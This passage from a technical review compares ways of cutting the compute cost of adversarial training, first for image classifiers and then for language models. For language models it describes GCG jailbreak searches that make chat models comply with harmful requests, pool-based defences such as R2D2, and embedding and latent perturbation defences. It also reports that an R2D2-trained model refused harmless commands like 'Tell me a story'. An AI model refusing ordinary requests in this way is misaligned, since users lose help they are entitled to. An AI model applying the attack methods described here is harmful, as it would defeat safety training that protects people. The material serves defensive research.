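| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 19.9% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 25.5% | 22.4% | 15.5% | 17.5% |

Training on easy pictures worked better than training on random ones in every row, with the widest margins on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was also higher, except with 5% of CIFAR-10. On 100 classes of ImageNet, where the method takes the same number of pictures from each class, easy pictures did two to three points better than random ones with 5% and 20% of the data, but one point worse with 40%.

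Ramesh and colleagues suggest that reselected coresets do badly on CIFAR-100 because hard pictures keep re-entering the subset. They did not test this, for example by letting a reselected coreset choose only from easy pictures. The coresets also did worse than random subsets on CIFAR-100 at 20% and above, which suggests that something other than hard pictures hurt their performance. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, gradient matching did much better than random selection, but those runs included the warm-up.

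The results have two larger gaps. They include no AutoAttack figures, and the comparison stops at 60% of the data. The comparison therefore shows that easy images are the better ones to keep, but does not show that dropping the others makes a network more robust.

### Do hard examples help or harm?

Losch and colleagues found that attacking hard classes spread robustness best, and that attacking only the easiest pictures was clearly worse than attacking random ones. This seems to contradict both Lee and Ramesh. Some of the conflict comes from the word "hard", because the advantage of attacking hard examples held for whole classes and not for individual pictures. A hard class such as cats includes plenty of ordinary cats, while the hardest individual pictures include outliers and mislabeled ones.

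The experiments also differ in design:

| | Losch and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures not chosen | Stay in training unperturbed | Leave training, usually for the last 20 epochs | Never enter training |
| Hardness | Uncertainty (entropy) of an ordinary classifier | How often the network mislabels the picture | Length of the input gradient in ordinary training |
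| Main budget | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |

The perturbation budget is the explanation with the best experimental support. Lee and colleagues varied the budget and found that pruning stopped helping as it shrank. At 2/255, removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 slightly lowered robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues' ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about as large when spread evenly over an image, though the match is not exact because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. The two studies therefore roughly agree at small budgets. They also agree at 8/255, where robust accuracy fell to zero when Losch and colleagues attacked only the hardest tenth of examples, and was 8.7% when Lee and colleagues trained on only the hardest fifth.

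What happens to the remaining pictures probably matters too. If a program attacks only the easy pictures and trains on the hard ones unperturbed, the network can still learn fragile features from the hard ones, which in Lee and colleagues' model contain no robust features. If it attacks the hard pictures instead, the network still trains on the easy ones, which contain robust features even when clean. This would explain why easy pictures are a poor choice to attack when the rest stay in training clean, but a good choice to keep when the rest are dropped. Nobody has tested this by selecting pictures with a single ranking and comparing the two ways of treating the rest. The closest evidence comes from Dolatabadi and colleagues, who found that robust accuracy fell five points when they added the unselected pictures back in clean form, but they had not chosen their coreset by difficulty.

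The measures of hardness can rank the same picture very differently. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network predicts "cat" with high confidence in every epoch. The entropy of its predictions is close to zero, so Losch and colleagues' main measure ranks the picture among the easiest, while Lee and colleagues' measure ranks it among the hardest. Yet changing the measure made little difference within either study. Losch and colleagues got similar results from three measures on CIFAR-100, and DPLS improved robustness with all four that Lee and colleagues tried. The choice of measure is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the conflict between the two studies.

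Early stopping accounts for another part. In Lee and colleagues' runs, robust test accuracy began to fall after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, just as the network began to fit the hard pictures. Losch and colleagues avoided this robust overfitting by stopping early. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest pictures from the start and tested the final network, robust accuracy rose 2.7 points, from 46.1% to 48.8%. When they removed a tenth of the data late in training, it rose only 0.8 points from a baseline of 51.8%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of early stopping, because the pruning began at different times. But the 51.8% baseline with all the pictures is three points higher than the 48.8% without the hardest ones.

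Class balance may explain some of the gain that remains. The hardest pictures in CIFAR-10 come mostly from five animal classes, so removing them also changes the mix of classes. Lee and colleagues checked this with TRADES by removing the hardest tenth of each class instead. Robust accuracy then stayed within 0.1 points of the 54.1% baseline across four measures of difficulty, compared with gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points when they ignored class. They conclude that balancing makes pruning less effective. Another possibility is that a good part of the benefit comes from training on fewer birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, and that removing hard pictures does very little in itself once training stops at the right time.

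## For the same compute, is it better to attack fewer examples or to weaken the attack?

Most studies of subsampling compare it with full adversarial training, which takes more compute. A developer who wants to halve the compute could also attack every picture with fewer steps, or train for fewer epochs. One equation covers all these choices. If training lasts E epochs on N examples, and choosing the subset takes no compute,

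$$\text{total passes}=E\times N\times(\rho K+1)$$

The table applies this equation to a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the timing formula from Johnson and Rim instead of the pass count.

| Setting | Passes per example per epoch | Total passes | Share of full passes | Share of full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on every picture | 11 | 55 million | 100% | 100% |
| Four steps on every picture | 5 | 25 million | 45% | 50% |
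| Ten steps on 45% of pictures | 5.5 | 27.5 million | 50% | 54% |
| Ten steps on every picture, 50 epochs | 11 | 27.5 million | 50% | 50% |

The equation depends only on the product ρK, so ten steps on a tenth of the examples take as many passes as one step on all of them. The running times can still differ because steps run in sequence. Cutting the attack from ten steps to four shortens that sequence, while attacking fewer examples still takes all ten steps, each on a smaller batch.

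Training for fewer epochs can even improve robust accuracy if the original run was too long. Dolatabadi and colleagues gained more than three points by cutting a run from 120 epochs to 60.

### Free adversarial training

Johnson and Rim sort the alternatives that take less compute than multi-step training into those that reuse computation, those that use fewer steps, and those that replace the search for adversarial examples with a penalty on the network's sensitivity. Their own 2026 method belongs to the last group. It takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps and matched three-step PGD training on MNIST, but only for perturbations up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

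The best-known way to reuse computation is free adversarial training, which *Adversarial Training for Free!* introduced in 2019. It uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, since also computing the gradient for the image adds little computation. It trains on each minibatch m times in a row, updating the perturbation each time, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total compute constant. Each new minibatch starts from the previous one's final perturbation.

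The table shows the original results for a wide ResNet. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| 2-step PGD | – | – | – | 67.9% | 17.1% | 2,053 |
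| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |

Free training took about as long as ordinary training and reached slightly higher robust accuracy than seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, cutting PGD from seven steps to two made training 2.5 times as fast but lowered robust accuracy by almost six points. But the seven-step runs were probably too long, so robust overfitting may have lowered their final scores.

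Other methods reuse different parts of the computation. YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, reuses the gradient at the first layer's output for several updates of the perturbation, so it needs fewer passes through the whole network. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries perturbations over from one epoch to the next. Researchers still use free training, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

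### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the single-step attack. They added a random change within the budget of 8/255, took one FGSM step of 10/255 and clipped the total change to the budget. They also used 16-bit arithmetic and a short training run in which the learning rate rose and then fell once.

All the CIFAR-10 runs in the next table use those two speed-ups. The test is 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

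| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

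Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, but when Wong and colleagues ran seven-step training with the same speed-ups, it scored 4.6 points higher than their best single-step run.

The speed-ups saved more time than the weaker attack did. On the same GPU, Mądry and colleagues' original training code would have taken 4,966 minutes, 72 times as long as the new seven-step run. The new run was faster partly because it used a smaller network and about a fifth as many epochs.

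To reach 45% robust accuracy, single-step training needed 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes. Seven-step PGD needed 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, and free training needed 80 epochs and 17.4 minutes. The budget equation gives 30 passes per example for the single-step run and 80 for each of the others, and the measured times are nearly proportional to these counts. Using the seven-step attack on a quarter of the examples takes an average of 2.75 passes per example per epoch, so it would have to reach 45% in 11 epochs to be as fast as single-step training.

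On ImageNet, single-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 in 12 hours on four GPUs. Free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours, or about 39 hours with 16-bit arithmetic.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two runs with 0.0% robust accuracy are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy often collapses within a single epoch, while accuracy against the training attack rises and can exceed clean accuracy.

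Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original picture, 2.0 halfway along the attack's step and 0.1 at the end. A single full step reaches only the point where the loss is 0.1, so training does not target the peak. PGD moves in smaller steps and can stop near the peak. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a network trained with a fixed step of 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was low for a step of 2/255 but high for a step of 6/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting*, because the network resists only certain sizes of change.

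This explains both failures in Wong and colleagues' table. Without a random start, a step of 8/255 always moves each pixel value to the edge of the budget. A step of 16/255 also reaches the edge from any starting point, because it is as large as the whole allowed range. In both cases the network never trains on smaller changes.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *More randomness.* Wong and colleagues used a random start. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues used larger random changes and left out the clipping.
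- *Penalties.* GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), penalises the network if its gradients point in different directions within the budget. This takes extra computation.
- *Early stopping.* Wong and colleagues ran PGD on one small minibatch during training and stopped when accuracy collapsed. This recovered 38.9% robust accuracy for the run without a random start, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.
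- *Adaptive steps.* The program shortens the step where the loss curves sharply.

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adapts the step with almost no extra computation. Let g be the gradient at the random starting point, p the signs of its entries, and g′ the gradient after the step. The program sets

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v},\qquad v\approx\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

where α₀ is a base step size and v is a running average over minibatches. The ratio v compares the slope of the loss after the step with the slope before it. If the slope has halved over a distance of α₀ and keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at 2α₀, where the loss peaks. The formula gives the same answer, since v = 0.5. If the loss is nearly linear, v is close to 1 and the program uses a preset maximum. It then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*, so the network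 trains on changes of many sizes. Training needs the backward pass at the attacked picture anyway, so g′ requires extending that pass by only one layer.

A related measure, the cosine similarity between g and g′, gives early warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 minibatches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but takes more computation.

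Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevents the collapse across datasets and networks with the same fixed settings. They also say many earlier remedies need separate tuning for each dataset and network, which uses up the time single-step training is meant to save. The evidence for SORA comes from its developers, so it is still sensible to check a single-step run against PGD during training.

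### Single steps and the choice of norm

The FGSM step suits an ℓ∞ budget because it would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear. The best change to the input, δ, would then maximise g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss, and under an ℓ∞ limit of ε the solution is δ = ε sign(g). For example, with g = (3, −1) and ε = 1, the best change is (1, −1), which raises the linear loss by 4.

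An ℓ2 budget also has an exact solution, εg/‖g‖₂, or about (0.95, −0.32) in this example, so a single-step ℓ2 attack is possible. But the single-step results above all use ℓ∞ budgets, and the random start and the step of 10/255 were chosen for those budgets. A perceptual budget like LPIPS has no such simple formula, though Dolatabadi and colleagues' coresets still worked with LPIPS.

### BulletTrain's uneven attacks

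BulletTrain (Hua et al., 2021) combines the two ways of saving attack steps by giving boundary examples, robust examples and outliers different numbers of steps. To decide how many examples count as robust, it multiplies the share that survived recent attacks by 0.8. If half survived, only the 40% with the highest scores get the shorter attack, so fewer vulnerable examples are treated as robust.

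In the main setting, boundary examples get ten steps, robust examples two and outliers none. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the three groups made up 28%, 54% and 18% of the pictures on average. The number of passes per example is therefore

$$0.28\times10+0.54\times2+0.18\times0+1=4.88$$

compared with 11 for full adversarial training. That predicts a speed-up of about 2.3, and the measured speed-up was 2.2. Full training took 44.8 hours for 76 epochs.

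| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, full | 84.9% | 56.6% | 1.0 |
| TRADES, BulletTrain | 85.9% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| MART, full | 84.2% | 57.4% | 1.0 |
| MART, BulletTrain with two steps for robust examples | 86.6% | 58.7% | 1.9 |
| MART, BulletTrain with one step for robust examples | 87.1% | 58.1% | 2.1 |

The TRADES result also held under longer attacks. With 100-step PGD and ten restarts, both networks kept 54.3% accuracy, and with 1,000 steps they differed by less than 0.1 points. AutoAttack would be a more varied test. When Li and colleagues added BulletTrain's uneven attacks to pruning, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only slightly.

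Hua and colleagues also applied the idea to AugMix, which makes networks resist ordinary damage such as blur and noise by training on altered copies of images. Making those copies for only 35% of CIFAR-10 images cut training time from 1.82 to 1.08 hours and left accuracy on damaged images at 88.8%.

### The comparison at equal compute

Hua and colleagues also ran TRADES with shorter attacks on every picture, which allows a direct comparison at similar training times. In the table, "10/2/0" means ten attack steps for boundary examples, two for robust examples and none for outliers.

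| Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on every picture | 84.9% | 56.6% | 1.0 |
| 4 on every picture | 84.2% | 54.0% | 2.2 |
| 10/2/0 | 85.9% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 on every picture | 84.5% | 53.5% | 2.5 |
| 10/0/0 | 87.5% | 52.1% | 2.7 |
| 5/2/0 | 85.9% | 56.2% | 2.7 |
| 2 on every picture | 85.4% | 50.6% | 3.0 |
| 3/2/0 | 86.7% | 55.9% | 3.0 |

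In this experiment, the 10/0/0 run, a partial attack with ρ = 0.26, had about the same robust accuracy as a weaker attack on every picture would give for the same training time. Interpolating between the two-step and three-step runs gives roughly 52.3% for the weaker attack at a speed-up of 2.7. The partial attack's clean accuracy was more than two points higher.

Combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone. Giving examples that already seemed robust two attack steps instead of none raised robust accuracy by more than four points and added about one pass per example. A short attack may be enough to keep these examples robust, which would explain why skipping them does so much harm.

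The last two rows are harder to explain. If the groups keep about the same shares, the 3/2/0 setting averages 1.9 attack steps per picture, almost the same as two steps on every picture. It only moves a few steps from outliers to boundary examples, yet robust accuracy is more than five points higher. This large gain also conflicts with the 2020 finding by Wang, Zou and colleagues that leaving misclassified pictures unattacked hurts robustness. Differences in step size may explain some of the gain. For robust examples, BulletTrain sets each step to 1.7ε divided by the number of steps, so two steps are more than enough to reach the edge of the budget. An independent group would need to rerun the comparison with equally tuned step sizes.

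In the same study, single-step training lowered robust accuracy to 4.5% with TRADES and 0.2% with MART, and adding GradAlign did not fix this. YOPO made TRADES 3.1 times as fast but lowered robust accuracy by ten points. The faster methods may therefore not work with a different loss without further tuning. Single-step training can still succeed, as Wong and colleagues' version did with the ordinary loss.

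Results from separate papers also suggest that the basic ways to halve compute reduce robustness by similar amounts. Attacking half the training images lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points in Losch and colleagues' ℓ2 experiments. Cutting TRADES from ten steps to four also lowered it by 2.7 points. In Wong and colleagues' seven-step PGD runs, going from about 40 epochs to 10 lowered it by nearly six points, or just under three for each halving. The networks, attacks and norms differ too much to rank the options, but none is clearly the best.

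### How much robustness more compute buys

A developer can also spend the saved compute on a larger network or more training data. This makes up for the lost robustness only if robust accuracy rises fast enough with compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their CIFAR-10 runs in 2024. For a network with P weights trained on D synthetic pictures of perfect quality, the predicted loss is

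$$L=\frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

The loss combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but no amount of training compute removes the 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

To see whether people would do better, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Some of the network's remaining error therefore comes from invalid test pictures.

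Under the scaling law, doubling the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 8% if P and D grow in the best proportion. With the best synthetic data in the study, that raises robust accuracy by about 1.8 points when it is near 60% and by about 0.8 points when it is near 74%.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, fitted a simpler line to AutoAttack results from earlier papers:

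$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 4.21\,\log_{10}(\text{training operations})-14.98$$

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. Its conversion formula implies a natural logarithm, but only base 10 gives accuracies below 100%, so the figures here use base 10. At 10²¹ operations the line predicts 73.4%, close to the best 2024 result. Multiplying compute by ten adds 4.2 points, and doubling it adds 1.3. Debenedetti and colleagues' 2023 curve is flatter, rising about 0.4 points per doubling near 60%.

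### What a saving is worth if reinvested

Stalder and colleagues' line gives a rough test for methods that save compute. If a method lowers robust accuracy by more than the saved compute could recover, the developer would do better with full adversarial training.

| Change | Speed-up | Robust accuracy lost (points) | Value of the saved compute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BulletTrain, 10/2/0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
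| BulletTrain, 3/2/0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Four steps on every picture | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Partial attack on boundary examples | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Partial attack on half the pictures (Losch and colleagues) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| One step instead of seven (Wong and colleagues) | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Training on a chosen 30% (Li and colleagues) | 3.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

Only BulletTrain passes the test. The comparison is approximate because the line comes from large runs with synthetic data, while the robustness losses come from small runs and mostly from PGD tests. It also assumes that these losses stay the same as training is scaled up. Still, most of them are well above the break-even value, so small errors in the line would not change the conclusion.

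How the developer uses the saved compute matters too. More epochs on the same 50,000 pictures may only cause robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues' results support growing the network and the data at about the same rate, so twice the compute would allow a network about 1.4 times as large and 1.4 times as many pictures. They also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6% with the same compute as the previous best run, by training a smaller network (79 million weights instead of 267 million) on more pictures. On Stalder and colleagues' line, that gain corresponds to about 1.6 times the compute.

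Subsampling would also work differently in such large runs. In the runs behind the scaling law, the network trained on almost every synthetic picture only once, so dropping a random half of the pictures would be the same as stopping halfway with a suitable learning-rate schedule. The program also could not rank pictures by how they behave over many epochs, so it would have to score each picture when it first appears. Scoring would add little compute, because one forward pass takes only about 4% of the compute of a ten-step TRADES update. With a practically unlimited supply of synthetic pictures, the program could score many more than it attacks and keep only the most useful ones, provided the score identifies them and generating the extra pictures takes little compute.

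## Does subsampling work for language models?

Subsampling could save more computation for language models than for image classifiers, because finding one adversarial prompt can take thousands of passes through the model, compared with ten or twenty for an adversarial image. Some training methods already reuse prompts from a pool instead of making a new one for every example. Other methods perturb numbers inside the model instead of the text, which takes so little computation that they can attack every example.

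### Why attacks on text take so long

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and passes the embeddings through its layers. An adversarial prompt makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse, or makes a text classifier return the wrong label. A common type is an ordinary prompt with a short string of tokens added, so the perturbation budget is measured in tokens.

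PGD does not work directly on tokens, because it relies on small changes and an attacker can only replace a token or leave it alone. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of ten tokens. An attack can use the gradient to find replacements that might work, but the gradient is only accurate for small changes, so the attack has to run the model on many candidates to find a good one.

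Most of the studies below use the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack, which tests candidates this way at every step. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to make one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for five steps of the search. A complete search takes hundreds of thousands of passes.

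By these numbers, attacking only a subset of examples would speed up training more for text than for images. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary training pass takes 3 and a five-step text search takes about 2,570, so training on an attacked prompt takes about 860 times as much compute as training on an unperturbed one. Attacking a fraction ρ of the prompts would give a speed-up of 4.0 at ρ = 0.25 and about 90 at ρ = 0.01. With a ten-step attack on images, the speed-ups were only 3.1 and 10, because the training pass that every example needs is a larger share of the compute.

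### R2D2: refreshing a few stored prompts

Mazeika and colleagues designed a pool-based method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They took the idea from free adversarial training, which starts each attack from an earlier perturbation. Their pool holds 180 adversarial prompts, each paired with the harmful reply that the attack tries to produce. Each update of the model goes as follows:

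1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model, starting from the stored version.
3. Compute a loss on these eight prompts that makes the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
4. Add an ordinary training loss on general conversations, so that the model stays useful.
5. Update the weights and keep the improved prompts in the pool.

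Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

The other 172 prompts become outdated because the weights keep changing. A prompt goes about 22 updates between draws on average, and about one in ten goes 50 updates without a refresh. But R2D2 uses the stored prompt only as a starting point for the next search, and the five steps adapt it to the current model before it enters the loss.

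A run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating eight new prompts for every update, at 20 minutes per prompt, would take about 1,330 GPU-hours for the search alone. By these figures, the pool made training at least ten times as fast.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an openly available model. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. Every other attack they tried also succeeded less often than on a similar model trained without attacks. The improvement was smaller for attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 6.5.

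Xhonneux and colleagues found a serious problem that MT-Bench did not detect. The R2D2 model refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Tests of whether a chat model has kept its abilities therefore also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

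### Howe and colleagues: reusing prompts without refreshing them

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used a growing pool to train text classifiers built from Pythia and Qwen2.5, two families of open models that come in many sizes. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive (the IMDB dataset) and checking whether two passwords match.

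In each round, their program attacks 200 training examples using the current model and adds the results to the pool. It then trains on 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are unperturbed. From the fourth round on, attacked examples make up 80% of the training set, although the number of new attacks per round equals only 20% of its size.

With partial attacks on images, ρ determines both the compute and the balance of the mixed objective. Keeping attacked examples in a pool separates the two, because the program can attack an example once and train on it many times. Over 60 rounds, training the smallest Pythia model took 12,000 attacks and used attacked examples 46,800 times, an average of about four uses per attack.

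Unlike R2D2, this method trains on stale prompts without updating them. To limit the damage, Howe and colleagues rank the pool by loss and by age, average the two ranks, and favour recent prompts with a high loss. A prompt 140 places lower in the combined ranking is half as likely to be selected, and one 1,400 places lower is about a thousandth as likely. In a pool of several thousand, most old, low-loss prompts are almost never selected.

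On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% after further rounds. Accuracy on unperturbed text usually stayed the same or rose. The program lengthened the attack from 8 to 64 steps during training because short attacks rarely succeeded against the later models.

All the prompts in such a pool come from one kind of attack, which limits what the model learns from them. Training on attack strings at the end of the prompt also protected the larger Pythia models when the string came slightly earlier, but it did not reliably protect models of any size when the string came at the beginning.

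### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search through tokens by running PGD on the embeddings. PGD can move each token's embedding only a limited distance, and the result usually matches no real token, so nobody could type it. The method is therefore useful only if robustness to these perturbations carries over to real prompts.

Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, while R2D2 needs 128.5 times as many passes to refresh one prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) also attributes this approach's efficiency to fast PGD searches in embedding space.

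Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial training on open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the harmful requests and adds ordinary training on harmless conversations. CAPO needs no harmless conversations because its loss penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, so it attacks every training example.

Robustness carried over to text in most of the tests. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT-trained model, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. A CAPO-trained version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack in the main comparison, but the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. When Phi-3-mini was trained with CAT instead, PAIR often succeeded against it.

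The robustness seems to come from the attack itself, since the same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve it. Training with a single-step attack gave about as much robustness as training with ten steps, but reduced general ability slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models.

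They report a 299-fold saving over a whole run, but this depends on how they configured R2D2. Their total of 165.6 million passes matches 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight prompts each. With the original settings, R2D2's search would take about 10.3 million passes, or 19 times CAPO's total of 553,000. The ratio of 128.5 per attacked prompt does not depend on these settings.

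### Compute per training example

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) perturbs the model's *activations*, the numbers that one of its inner layers produces. Each attack step saves some computation because its backward pass can stop at that layer. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with CAT, the growing-pool method of Howe and colleagues (which they call R2D2), and a version of LAT they developed that needs less computation.

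Their version saves compute by updating only a small added module, with at most 0.02% as many weights as the model, and by searching for perturbations on a reduced copy of the model. In effect, the search subsamples neurons instead of examples. To make the copy, the method removes the quarter of the feed-forward neurons with the least influence on the loss. The feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the model's weights. The method then applies the perturbation it finds to the full model.

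The table shows results on IMDB. Compute is in trillions of arithmetic operations per 512-token training example, including the search. The last column is the ratio of this compute to that of ordinary training of all the weights, which is calculated from the same formulas. Lower attack success is better. "Random" is an attack that tries random strings of tokens.

| Model | Method | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Random success | Compute | Multiple of ordinary training |
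|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No defence | 98% | 97% | 93% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Growing pool | 100% | 58% | 8% | 3,750.4 | 163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAT | 95% | 2% | 0% | 167.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 98% | 8% | 1% | 184.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reduced-copy LAT | 98% | 15% | 5% | 139.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | No defence | 100% | 99% | 98% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Growing pool | 96% | 35% | 7% | 331.2 | 35 |
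| Qwen2.5 3B | LAT | 95% | 10% | 6% | 66.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | CAT | 97% | 35% | 3% | 75.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reduced-copy LAT | 98% | 26% | 38% | 39.2 | 4.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | No defence | 97% | 97% | 73% | – | – |
| Pythia 1.4B | Growing pool | 100% | 19% | 5% | 161.7 | 40 |
| Pythia 1.4B | LAT | 96% | 14% | 1% | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | CAT | 98% | 19% | 4% | 32.2 | 8.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Reduced-copy LAT | 94% | 33% | 14% | 19.6 | 4.9 |

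LAT used between a twentieth and a fifth of the pool method's compute, even though it attacked every example, and all three models were more robust to GCG when trained with it. Even with a pool, searching through text took at least 97% of the pool method's compute. The multiple is much higher for Llama than for the other models partly because its training batches were half as large, which spread the search over fewer training examples, but this explains only about a factor of two.

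The comparison probably underestimates the pool. He et al. trained it for only four to seven rounds and note that more rounds might improve it. They also tested with a ten-step GCG attack on 100 examples, while Howe et al. used up to 128 steps and 500 examples. With so few examples, gaps of a few points, such as 14% versus 19%, could easily be due to chance.

The ranking can reverse on shorter text. The password prompts have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token attack changes a large part of the input. With Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded on 4% of examples against the pool-trained model, compared with 88% for LAT, 52% for the reduced-copy version and 92% with no defence. Perturbing activations was a poor substitute for attacking the text on this task. On spam detection, the pool method (11%) also beat ordinary LAT (29%), but the reduced-copy version did about as well (8%).

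Together, the small module and the reduced copy lowered compute by 29.6% on average compared with LAT. The reduced copy alone saves about 20%, but how well it works depends on which neurons remain. In the Pythia experiments on IMDB, GCG attacks succeeded 95% of the time when a random quarter of the neurons was removed, 33% when the quarter was chosen carefully, and 26% with the complete model. Removing half of the neurons raised the rate to 89% even with careful selection. When the small module and reduced copy were used together, measured time per step was 31.8% lower than LAT's on Pythia but only 12.7% lower on Qwen, compared with the 41% or so expected from Qwen's operation count. Fixed overheads used up part of the saving, as they did with images.

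### How defence compute grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) is a preregistered reanalysis of the Pythia data that Howe and colleagues released, covering eight classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. It measures the total compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until a 128-step GCG attack succeeds on at most 10% of examples. The success rate must also stay at or below 10% at the next checkpoint tested, and clean accuracy must stay within two points of its starting value.

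Canale then fitted a power law:

$$B(N)=aN^{\alpha}$$

Here B is the compute needed, N is the number of weights in the model and a is a constant. The exponent α describes how the required compute grows with model size, not with the attacked fraction or the amount of training data.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Extra compute for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
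| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength (which of two words is longer) | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

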